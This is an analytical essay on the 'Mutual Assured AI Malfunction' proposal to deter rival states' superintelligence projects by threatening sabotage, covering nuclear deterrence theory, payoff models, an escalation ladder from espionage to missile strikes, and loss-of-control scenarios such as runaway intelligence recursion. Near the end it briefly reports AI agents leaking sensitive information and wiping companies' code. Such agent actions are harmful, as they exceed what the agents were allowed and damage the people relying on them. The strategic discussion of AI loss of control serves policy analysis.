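# Deterring rival states' AI projects by threat of sabotage: the case for it and the instability it may cause

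## What is deterrence by sabotage, and who proposed it for AI?

Deterrence by sabotage means discouraging a rival's AI project by threatening to disable it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the best-known version in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argued that great powers will hold one another back from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because a state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

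### Punishment and denial

One state deters another by persuading it that taking some step would bring it more harm than benefit. The idea is much older than nuclear weapons. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham supposed that criminals weigh the likely punishment for a crime against what they would gain from it. A threat deters only if the other side notices and believes it, even when the state making the threat has the forces to carry it out.

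Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by convincing the attacker that it will suffer for it. A government that threatens to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, for example, may be unable to stop the invading army. Deterrence by denial instead persuades the attacker that the attempt will fail, as when a country stations enough troops on its border to hold off an invader. Most strategists think denial is more reliable, because an opponent can see the troops, whereas a government that threatens punishment may lose the will to carry it out.

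In rough notation, suppose a government thinks a step will bring a gain *G* with probability *p* and a loss *C* with probability *q*. The government holds back if *pG* − *qC* is worse than what it expects from doing nothing. Denial lowers *p*, and punishment raises *q* or *C*. A government may still act against poor odds if it expects doing nothing to be worse. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 despite such odds, partly because its leaders had convinced themselves that they had to act.

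The threat of sabotage deters mostly by denial, because a state has less reason to start a project that it expects rivals to corrupt or destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues also include some deterrence by punishment, since they mention threats against a rival's assets outside AI.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

Sabotage is a way of striking early. In *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, Karl Mueller and colleagues distinguish two motives for doing so. A government attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to attack and would rather strike first than second. Their model case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War and which they call arguably the only unambiguous case in a century. A government attacks preventively when no enemy attack is imminent but it would rather fight now than later, usually because it expects the balance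 of power to move against it. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive.

International law accepts truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually rejects preventive attack. A government considering preemption has to judge from intelligence whether existing forces are about to move, while one considering a preventive attack has to forecast capabilities that don't exist yet, and its forecast can be badly wrong. German leaders in 1914, for example, feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, and they overestimated how fast the Russian economy was growing.

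By these definitions, sabotaging an unfinished AI project is preventive, since the danger lies in what the finished system might do. Hendrycks and colleagues generally use that word, but "preemptive" also appears, for instance in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Time article that presented their paper to a wider public. The slip is understandable because, as RAND notes of Osirak, a strike against a distant threat can sometimes work only before a certain point, and the pressure to decide by then feels much like the pressure before an imminent attack.

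### Mutual assured destruction and the fear of going second

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for about four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Both countries then built arsenals large enough to destroy the other, and eventually both had to accept that neither could win a nuclear war. This standoff is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first, so neither gains by attacking. The Time article credits MAD with preventing catastrophic conflict for decades. That may well be right, but the absence of such a war is weak evidence for it, since perhaps neither government wanted one.

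Mutual assured destruction (MAD) depends on each side having a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate even after absorbing an attack. In the mid-1950s, analysts at RAND showed that a well-planned first strike on an opponent's nuclear weapons might leave the opponent unable to retaliate. A large arsenal that vulnerable deters very little and may even invite an attack. The superpowers eventually secured their second-strike capabilities, largely by putting missiles on submarines that the other side could not reliably find.

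A secure second strike is also the main requirement for what strategists call stability. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) observed that people who want to redefine the term have never agreed on a definition. In the narrowest sense listed by Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START arms talks, stability means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability).

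Crisis stability can fail even between governments that would both prefer peace. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could be led to attack by their expectations of each other. If each sees a small chance that the other will attack by surprise, each has a small reason to go first. Each also knows that the other has this reason, so their fears reinforce each other and the chance of attack grows. Schelling described this as a "multiplier" effect. It requires a first-strike incentive, which is an advantage that a state expects from attacking now rather than waiting. If both sides can retaliate whatever happens, neither gains by going first.

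This reasoning implies that defences can be dangerous, which many people find perverse. A missile shield that could not stop a full attack might still stop the weaker retaliation of a country that has just lost most of its missiles. The shield's owner then has more reason to strike first, and its rival, knowing this, has more reason to strike even sooner. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which deliberately left both countries exposed by strictly limiting such shields. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, his idea of stability arguably supplied the treaty's intellectual framework, but American practice never fitted the idea neatly because Washington also pursued nuclear coercion, and the two aims often conflicted. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, but Hendrycks and colleagues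 still take it as a model. They want formal understandings that states will not fortify their giant datacentres against attack.

### Why a race is a structural risk

Schelling's two players reach disaster without malice and without any machine breaking down. The AI policy term for this kind of danger is structural risk, which comes from the incentives and circumstances in which people act. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added this category because it objected to sorting all harm from AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that people intend, such as a fraudster using a synthetic voice to trick someone out of a password. Accidents are harm from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. The paper's leading example of structural risk is AI that becomes good enough at sifting data to track hidden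 missiles and submarines. The system works as its makers intended, but governments that no longer trust their ability to retaliate after a first strike come under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if their aims are purely defensive.

One way to recognise a structural risk is to imagine changing a single actor's behaviour. If the risk is structural, the chance of harm stays roughly the same, whereas stopping a fraudster or making an engineer more careful reduces the harm they might cause a good deal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah said that the fault lies in the structure and that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

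Real cases are often mixed. When an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, it was an accident with an underlying structural cause. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They worried that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

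A race between states to build superintelligence fits the structural description well. If one government stops because it decides it might lose control of such a system, its rival cannot be sure that it has really stopped and still stands to gain by carrying on, so most of the danger remains. This can happen even if neither government is reckless by temperament. Hendrycks and colleagues think that competition could push officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind. A regulator can change incentives like these for everyone in a country at once, but, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, there is no overarching authority to do this between countries.

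### The proposal of March 2025

*Superintelligence Strategy* came out in a standard and a longer "expert" version. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the Center for AI Safety introduced the authors as its director (Hendrycks), a former chief executive of Google (Schmidt) and the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers (Wang). The alliance was slightly odd, because two years earlier the Center had published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

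Their strategy has three parts, and deterrence is the one that deals with great powers. They argue that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of its AI. It may gain a strategic monopoly, meaning enough power to impose its will on all other states, including nuclear powers, or it may lose control of the AI and endanger everybody. Rivals therefore have reason to interfere, by means ranging from espionage and covert tampering to missile strikes on datacentres.

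Nonproliferation aims to limit what terrorists and small pariah states can do, since Hendrycks and colleagues consider them too unpredictable to deter. States would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) from theft. Competitiveness means building national strength through drones, military use of AI and, above all, domestic chip factories, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut the West off from its supply of the best chips. Export controls and chip subsidies were familiar policies by 2025, but the organised threat of sabotage was new.

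Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks on datacentres. They say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist between major powers, as Cold War analysts described MAD. This is only half convincing. They do argue that MAIM is the default condition, whether or not anybody adopts it. But they also advise states to expand their means of cyberattack on AI projects, and the Time article urges the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". These are policy recommendations and need to be justified as such.

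That defence includes arguments against three alternatives. One is a hands-off strategy, which would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Companies could sell chips to any buyer and openly release the weights of advanced models. Supporters of this strategy believe that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI gives attackers the advantage when they use engineered viruses or target power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave known software flaws unfixed for years.

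A voluntary moratorium would halt AI development, either immediately or when tests reveal a hazardous ability such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that militaries want exactly those abilities. They add that there is no way to verify that a rival is keeping within agreed limits, so each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

Under the monopoly strategy, a single project would try to reach superintelligence before anyone else. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, suggested a "Manhattan Project" to do this. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that satellites would easily spot such a site, that it would be vulnerable to attack, and that China would not wait passively for the result.

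Their objection to a moratorium also applies to their own proposal, because a state that can't tell whether its rival has stopped will also struggle to tell when its rival has gone too far. They answer that espionage can provide some of the missing information, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. On this reading, MAIM is more a way to enforce agreements than a substitute for them.

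To show that leaders do contemplate such attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues cite two episodes from the nuclear age. By their account, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a firm pacifist, proposed a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it could grow too powerful. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both episodes support the claim that fear of a rival's future strength can lead people to consider extreme measures. But they are poor precedents for deterrence, because neither involves a state that gave up a programme because it expected an attack. The United States attacked neither country, and both built the bomb, China in 1964.

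The temptation to attack early is a structural risk because even governments that want only to be safe can feel it. MAIM would use that temptation to counter another structural risk, the race to superintelligence. This could make the race less intense, or it could create a new structural risk in which states that fear sabotage hide their work or attack first.

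## How is the threat of sabotage meant to work?

The argument of Hendrycks and colleagues has four steps:

1. If a rival builds superintelligence, it endangers other states whether or not it keeps control of the system.
2. Those states will therefore act to disable the project before the rival can finish it.
3. Such projects are easy to disable.
4. Each state expects this to happen to its own project, so it holds back.

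The threat of sabotage deters states only if they expect it to be carried out. If states had the motive and the means but did not expect sabotage from one another, they would often sabotage each other's projects without deterring anyone. Much of the paper's policy advice is about creating that expectation and keeping it from turning into panic.

### From danger to restraint

A rival that kept control of superintelligence could use it to develop weapons, and one breakthrough might take away other states' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. For example, AI could find submarines in the open ocean or help design a good missile shield, as Hendrycks said in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). If the rival lost control, even its allies would be in danger. A rival's good intentions would do little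 to reassure other states. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

States would have to act early because of what Hendrycks and colleagues call intelligence recursion, in which AIs design the next generation of AIs fully autonomously. In the interview, Hendrycks imagined OpenAI going from about 200 researchers to 100,000 AI researchers, all world-class and working at a hundred times human speed. This might produce superintelligence in about a year, so a rival that waited for proof would probably act too late.

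Commentators disagree about how likely governments are to attack. In the Time article, Hendrycks and Schmidt ask American readers to imagine that China is about to build superintelligence first. They think Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacentres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would do much the same if the Americans were ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hardly risk nuclear war over a rival's ostensibly harmless research. But they think a state might take that risk if it could see that its rival's AIs were undergoing an intelligence explosion. Earlier critics had doubted that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that intelligence agencies and cyber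 commands already spy on foreign technology and prepare to disrupt it, which is a good answer for mild forms of interference but gives much less reason to expect missile strikes.

Proponents argue that these projects are easy to disable because the largest datacentres are so big, expensive and hot that they are hard to hide or bury, and because most AI companies have lax security.

The last step, from expected sabotage to restraint, depends on how much a state loses if its project fails. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign rough payoffs to racing and holding back. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because racing is dangerous. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both held back than if they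 both raced. The paper then lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, partly because a rival could steal the leader's AI models or sabotage its project. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

The same numbers can be used to work out how reliable sabotage must be to deter a state from racing. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage succeeds against a state that races alone, and let *L* be that state's payoff if it does succeed. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *s*) + *sL*, and mutual restraint is still worth 3. If a wrecked project leaves the racer with 1, because it has wasted a fortune and made enemies, it should hold back once *s* is above one third. If *L* is 2, *s* has to be above one half. But if *L* is 3, so that the racer ends up no worse off than if it had never tried, it should always race. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues made this objection, arguing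 that a state that gives up its programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival attacked.

So sabotage has to leave the racer worse off than restraint would have. There is reason to think it often would, since a frontier project costs billions of dollars and an attack may do lasting damage to its hardware. But because *s* is the racer's own estimate, even an excellent capability for sabotage won't deter a racer that doesn't know about it.

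### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They rank the possible hostile moves from mild to severe on an escalation ladder.

The lowest step is espionage, which does no damage by itself but lets a government learn how far a rival has got and what it would have to hit. The next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders quietly spoil part of the work so that the finished AI performs worse than intended. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. If quiet methods are too weak, a state may turn to overt cyberattacks, which disrupt a datacentre or its supporting infrastructure in ways the owner can't mistake for a fault.

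The next step up is physical attacks on datacentres, for example with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think some leaders may consider such attacks but probably won't need them. The highest step is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI or climbs the existing escalation ladders for conventional and nuclear conflict.

The quietest attacks are the least likely to start a war, but they also send the weakest warning. Training a large AI system is unpredictable, so a developer whose system turns out badly may blame a bug and try again. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state that would never learn who was responsible. They seem right that the state needn't know the culprit's identity, but it must still believe that somebody will sabotage its project, and it won't conclude that from a run of apparent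 bad luck. An overt attack would convince the state, but it would also be a public humiliation that its government may feel obliged to answer.

### Keeping the threat from getting out of hand

Jason Ross Arnold sums up the proposal in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* by writing that MAIM "emerges naturally, but requires maintenance." Hendrycks and colleagues recommend many maintenance measures, most of which make sense only with a particular failure in mind.

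**Misreading an attack.** A government that finds foreign hackers in a datacentre's power supply could mistake the intrusion for the start of a war. The paper therefore advises rivals to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that each side knows the steps, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Each side could then more easily recognise an attack on an AI project as limited to that purpose. Each would also know beforehand that the other was ready to carry out such an attack, which would raise the racer's estimate of *s*.

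If a state can stop a rival's AI project only by bombing it, then in a crisis it must choose between bombing and giving in. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to expand their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack. They regard cyberattacks as less provocative than physical strikes, and some would leave few signs of an intrusion.

Datacentres should be far from cities, so that an attack on one doesn't kill large numbers of civilians. The precedent is the nuclear strategy of city avoidance, which meant aiming weapons at military bases instead of population centres. Hendrycks pointed out in the interview that distance also matters for cyberattacks. An attacker may prefer to disable the power plant that serves a datacentre, which would be much more inflammatory if the plant also supplied a city.

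Hardening an AI project means making it more difficult to sabotage, through security, burial, dispersal or spare capacity. This is normally sensible, but under MAIM it can invite attack, much as building a missile shield can. A rival that expects to lose its chance of stopping the project has a reason to act at once, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that even rumours of hardening could have this effect. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if projects could resist cyberattack and other kinds of sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

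This advice is hard to reconcile with the nonproliferation part of the same strategy, which tells companies to protect their model weights from theft. Hendrycks responded in the interview that companies should not try to secure themselves against a superpower. He thought that doing so would take many years, drive away much of their workforce (many leading researchers in American companies are Chinese nationals) and make the world less stable. An AI company would then need security good enough to stop terrorists and criminals but not good enough to stop Chinese intelligence. Security within such a narrow range would be hard to achieve deliberately and very difficult to defend before Congress.

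The threat of sabotage would do little to restrain terrorists. If they got hold of large numbers of advanced AI chips, they could start a dangerous project without caring much what happened to it. Stopping chip smuggling is therefore part of the deterrence plan as well as an aim in its own right.

**Attacking the wrong datacentre.** The same kind of chip can train a dangerous new system or answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on how to tell destabilising projects from ordinary services, so that nobody cripples a datacentre that was only running a chatbot. I think the case for this measure is stronger than they make it, because a state that expects attacks on its ordinary AI services too loses out even when it holds back. In the numbers above, restraint is then worth less than 3, so the threat deters less.

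Spies can be wrong, and a government that only half trusts its spies may attack too early or too late. To correct this, states would demand inspections under threat of sabotage. These would be modelled on the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Human inspectors inside a datacentre might carry away trade secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that would examine the work on site and report only whether it broke the rules. They admit that this idea is speculative.

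An inspection can reveal a violation but not end it, so a state may still have to attack to stop a rival's project. A joint off-switch would let rivals halt a project by an agreed mechanism, without cyberattacks or missiles. It is the most cooperative of the measures and the furthest from what states do now, since a government would have to give a rival some power over its most valuable technology.

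### Is this already the default?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is the default and that states should maintain it. They are inconsistent about the first claim. In the abstract, MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In the summary it is "already approaching", and in their answers to common questions it "may soon exist". In the Time article, it will become the default once nations recognize the possibility.

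These versions differ in substance. Datacentres may well be vulnerable today, and governments may already have a motive to attack them, but deterrence also requires governments to expect attacks. Hendrycks said in the interview that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and that he didn't think the idea was on China's radar. By his own account, then, "already" was too strong in March 2025. At most, the vulnerability and the motive existed. Only evidence of how governments behave can show whether they have since begun to act as the theory predicts.

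The normative claim needs its own defence, because a default can be bad. An unrestrained race, for example, might also be a default. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly argue that if states are going to be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, it is better that they follow understood steps, keep AI facilities away from cities and have some way to check their suspicions. This is a reasonable argument for several of the measures, such as remote siting and inspections, which would be useful even to someone who disliked the threat. It is a weaker argument for building up cyber arsenals, which could make sabotage less violent but also more tempting.

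### How the standoff is supposed to end

MAIM is meant to delay the most dangerous AI projects through the threat of sabotage. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will meanwhile grow rich from ordinary uses of AI. Richer states would have more to lose from conflict, and relations between them might improve. They could then begin a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated agreement to share the benefits. Eventually, they could develop superintelligence together.

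So the objection is to one state building superintelligence alone and in a hurry. Hendrycks similarly said in the interview that he expected states to block an intelligence explosion unless it happened on more agreeable terms, probably much later.

The threat of sabotage might stop a state from going ahead alone, but it can't make rivals trust one another, and it doesn't settle how to divide the benefits or who should supervise the recursion. The hope is that prosperity and time will resolve these problems. The paper presents this more as a possibility than a prediction, and a long standoff could just as easily leave the rivals more suspicious.

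### The restatement of September 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja defended MAIM in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and the Center for AI Safety funds. They now start from a "default regime of unstructured preemption", which states could turn into MAIM by agreeing on escalation ladders, talking about red lines and checking on one another. This is more modest and more plausible than saying that MAIM is itself the default, but it gives up some of the original appeal, which was that deterrence would arise without much negotiation. They say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, but concede that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

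Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) play down the comparison with mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disables a rival's project because it sees the project as a threat. They call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions it is prevention, and Iran is an odd example of deterrence because the need for repeated attacks suggests that the threat of attack did not stop the programme.

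Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to race. Rivals could begin with mild interference and escalate, which would show the racer that they were serious. They could reserve the worst threats for especially risky methods, above all intelligence recursion, to push the racer towards safer ones. The racer would also have to spend money on protecting itself that it could otherwise have spent on research. If it hardened its project anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

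Slowing a racer down is a much easier standard to meet than stopping it, and some of this argument seems right. A state might well choose a less provocative research method if that made an attack less likely. But the argument about hardening conflicts with the rest of MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid hardening because it makes a standoff unstable, while Hendrycks and Khoja count its cost as a benefit. Hardening leaves a racer poorer but also harder to stop quietly, so the next steps are likely to be violent. Hardening also isn't clear proof of belligerence, since a state might do it because somebody has been sabotaging its datacentres.

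Hendrycks and Khoja offer intelligence recursion as a red line, meaning a threshold whose crossing brings a response. They think it would clearly justify disruption, but they don't think the line has to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. Continuing talks could clarify a vague line over time.

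Rehman and colleagues had also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits a state that seeks total dominance, and that its rivals would be acting in self-defence. They blame the race to superintelligence itself for many of the other dangers that critics attribute to MAIM, such as attacks based on poor intelligence. They have a point, since governments would have poor intelligence about one another's projects with or without MAIM. But a policy of preparing for sabotage affects what governments do with that intelligence, so it would be partly responsible for the result.

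The most important argument in the restatement is that deterrence could lead to verified agreements. A wary government won't accept a voluntary halt unless it can detect cheating and respond. Spying and sabotage are a crude way to do both without anybody's consent. Once these methods have made an all-out race look unattractive, states may prefer to replace them with more reliable ones, such as tracking chips and letting AI systems inspect datacentres. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can adopt a more stable system. During those years, states would still have to depend on espionage and threats, and the risk of a mistaken attack would be highest.

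## Which AI risks does it claim to reduce?

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about three dangers from advanced AI. They propose MAIM mainly to deter a state's bid for dominance, and they also expect it to reduce the chance of losing control of AI in a race. They rely on nonproliferation to address the third danger, misuse by terrorists.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that the risks of loss of control and misuse would be lower in a world of sabotage threats than in one of lightly regulated companies, much like today's, but that the risk of war would be higher. They rate loss of control as medium rather than high, misuse as low rather than high, and war as high rather than medium. They rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium in both worlds.

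These ratings are rough judgements. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, and they give a halt their best scores. Their low rating for misuse is surprising, since Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that sabotage would stop terrorists.

### Bids for strategic monopoly

MAIM's direct target is a state's bid for strategic monopoly. If the threat of sabotage fails to deter the bid, rivals can still stop it, at least for a while, by carrying out the sabotage.

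Rivals have to recognise the bid in time, whether they threaten or attack. Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors at RAND, doubts that there will be much to recognise. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", faster in some fields than in others. Rivals would then have to pick out the dangerous steps from many ordinary improvements. Mazarr isn't very troubled by this, because he thinks such gradual progress would never give one state the chance to impose absolute hegemony. But the difficulty would matter a great deal if many small advantages eventually added up to a monopoly.

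Threats of sabotage between states also give people little protection from their own governments. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators within the United States. MAIM would reduce that risk by preventing the monopoly. But a government could probably entrench itself at home with much weaker AI, and foreign powers would have little reason to risk a conflict to stop it.

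### Loss of control in a race

Hendrycks and colleagues say that people could lose control of AI in three ways. Societies might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer manage without AI. Somebody might deliberately release an AI to act on its own. Or developers might accidentally lose control by starting an intelligence recursion that moved too fast for them to steer.

Loss of control can therefore fall under misuse, accident or structural risk, depending on how it happens. Even the runaway recursion is part accident and part structural risk. Nobody intends it, but the developers are hurrying because they are in a race, much as competition helped persuade Uber's engineers to turn off the emergency brake. MAIM is meant to address this pressure to hurry.

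Hendrycks and colleagues use the Manhattan Project to show how far an AI race could lower standards. Some of the project's scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the project, would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance of such a catastrophe. Officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more, over 30,000 times as high. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and write that it would amount to "global Russian roulette" if several powers took the gamble.

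The physicists could estimate their risk from what they knew about nuclear reactions, but nobody can do the same for a recursion. *Against racing to AGI* points out that there can be no decisive evidence on how hard such systems are to control until somebody builds sufficiently capable ones. A government that applied Compton's limit today would have to forbid a recursion, since no developer could show that the risk was below that limit.

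Officials would presumably accept a 10% risk only because they thought the alternative was to let a rival win. The threat of sabotage lets them hold back and stop the rival instead. But a government will hold back for this reason only if it trusts its own spies and hackers to stop the rival. Otherwise, it may keep racing as insurance.

The threat also gives a racing state little incentive to run a recursion more safely, because rivals that fear domination have as much to fear from a recursion under firm control as from a reckless one, and arguably more. The state might, however, avoid an attack by switching to a slower method, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope.

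Barnett and Scher raise a related problem. Even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, they might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. Deterrence would then work only if each feared an accident enough to sabotage the other's project for that reason alone. Governments that take the danger seriously might, but Rendall and colleagues observe that the current Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would share human aims. It's hard to imagine such a government threatening China mainly over an accident it doesn't expect.

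### What is the delay worth?

If MAIM works, it gains time. *Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why time might help. An AI developer has a capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most capable AI it could build safely. The developer is safe as long as its frontier stays within its safety range. Tests can show when the frontier is getting too close to the limit of that range, but they are of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping.

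If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it, so they will have learned less by the time AI reaches a dangerous level. Racing also diverts people and computing power from safety work to staying ahead.

Supporters of racing reply that slowing frontier AI development would also slow safety research. They argue that researchers learn more about controlling very capable systems when they have such systems to study, and that capable AIs can do some of the research themselves.

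Both arguments fit into one formula. Let *v* be the number of capability levels that developers climb each year. Let safety research advance by *a* + *bv* each year, where *a* is the part that takes calendar time however fast the frontier moves, and *bv* is the part that comes from having better AIs. If the dangerous level is *K* levels away, developers reach it in *K*/*v* years. By then, safety research has advanced by

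*K*(*a*/*v* + *b*).

Slowing AI progress (lowering *v*) increases only the *a*/*v* part, which doubles if the speed is halved. If *a* is zero, as it is when nobody does any safety work, delay adds nothing. Developers face the same danger later with the same knowledge, so an accident is no less likely when it comes. People do get more years of life before a later catastrophe, but that is a much smaller benefit than avoiding it.

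There are good reasons to think *a* is well above zero. Parliaments take time to pass laws and governments take time to negotiate agreements, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that there is a limit to how much better AI can speed these processes up. A red line at intelligence recursion would also make the delay come at a useful point, because developers could spend longer using their best permitted AIs for safety work without letting them design their successors unsupervised.

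But a foreign threat can't make companies use a delay for safety research. OpenAI, for example, promised a fifth of its computing power to a team that would work out how to control superintelligence, reportedly failed to deliver it, and disbanded the team in 2024. A company that sees no profit in safety research might use the delay to improve its products instead.

Sabotage could even make *a* smaller. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to increase secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on safety, and fear of sabotage would probably do the same. Companies would guard datacentres with money they might have spent on research. Covert tampering would also make a model's strange behaviour harder to diagnose, because researchers would not know whether they had made a mistake or somebody had corrupted the training. If they missed the damage and released the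 model, the sabotage itself could cause an accident.

A long delay also brings risks. If the standoff carried a 1% chance of war each year, for example, the chance over ten years would be nearly 10%. And the delay can't last indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, and then there could be too many projects to watch, let alone sabotage. The case for MAIM as a safety measure therefore depends on a serious research programme that starts early in the delay.

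### Misuse by terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence for states, because threats can change what states intend to do, and nonproliferation for terrorists, whom governments have to deny the capability to attack. Barnett and Scher add that because the threat of retaliation does little to deter suicide terrorists, defenders have to be able to block every kind of attack that AI makes possible.

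Sabotage is also poorly suited to stopping terrorists from using AI. A terrorist group does not need to train a frontier system if it can steal a model or download an openly released one. Destroying the datacentre where the model was trained would not remove the copies.

Mazarr calls MAIM the "linchpin" of the strategy and says that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it as a way of "mitigating all three dangers". He is right that deterrence is the most prominent part, but their text doesn't support his claim that it is meant to address all three dangers. They justify sabotage by what happens if a rival keeps or loses control of its superintelligence, and they deal with terrorists under nonproliferation.

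Deterrence might help indirectly against terrorists, who would have only weaker systems to steal if states kept one another's AI at a low level. Barnett and Scher imagine a regime in which the threat of interference stalls AI progress generally, which may be why they rate the risk of misuse as low. MAIM is narrower, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare ordinary AI services and keep competing in AI. A system far short of superintelligence might still help someone make a virus or attack a power grid, so most of the protection against terrorists would have to come from nonproliferation.

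The two policies can also conflict, since nonproliferation requires strong security and sabotage requires weak security. If a company kept its defences weak to preserve stability but made them too weak, criminals might get in as well.

### Gradual surrender and everyday accidents

*Against racing to AGI* describes a catastrophe that happens even though every AI does what its user wants. Companies and governments rely on AI more and more because their competitors do, until people can no longer correct the systems that run their societies. Sabotage offers little protection against this because there is no single project to disable, and each step looks like a sensible decision to save money or time.

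The rest of the strategy might even speed the process up. The part on competitiveness encourages states to adopt drones and military AI, and states that dare not race to superintelligence may compete harder over how widely they use the AI they already have. Rendall and colleagues worry that some governments could even let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

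MAIM would also do little to prevent accidents with AI systems already in use. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects "normal AI accidents" to become a permanent feature of life. He takes the idea from Charles Perrow, who argued that failures in complex, tightly connected systems interact in unforeseeable ways, so some accidents are inevitable whatever safety devices people install. Jackson's examples include AI agents that leaked sensitive information or wiped companies' code. In a survey of firms already using AI, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

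Most such accidents fall far short of a national catastrophe, though Jackson thinks their combined damage could cancel out much of the benefit of AI. He proposes deploying AI more carefully and making societies better at recovering when it fails. A foreign government has no reason to threaten a datacentre over the risk that an AI agent there might delete a retailer's files.

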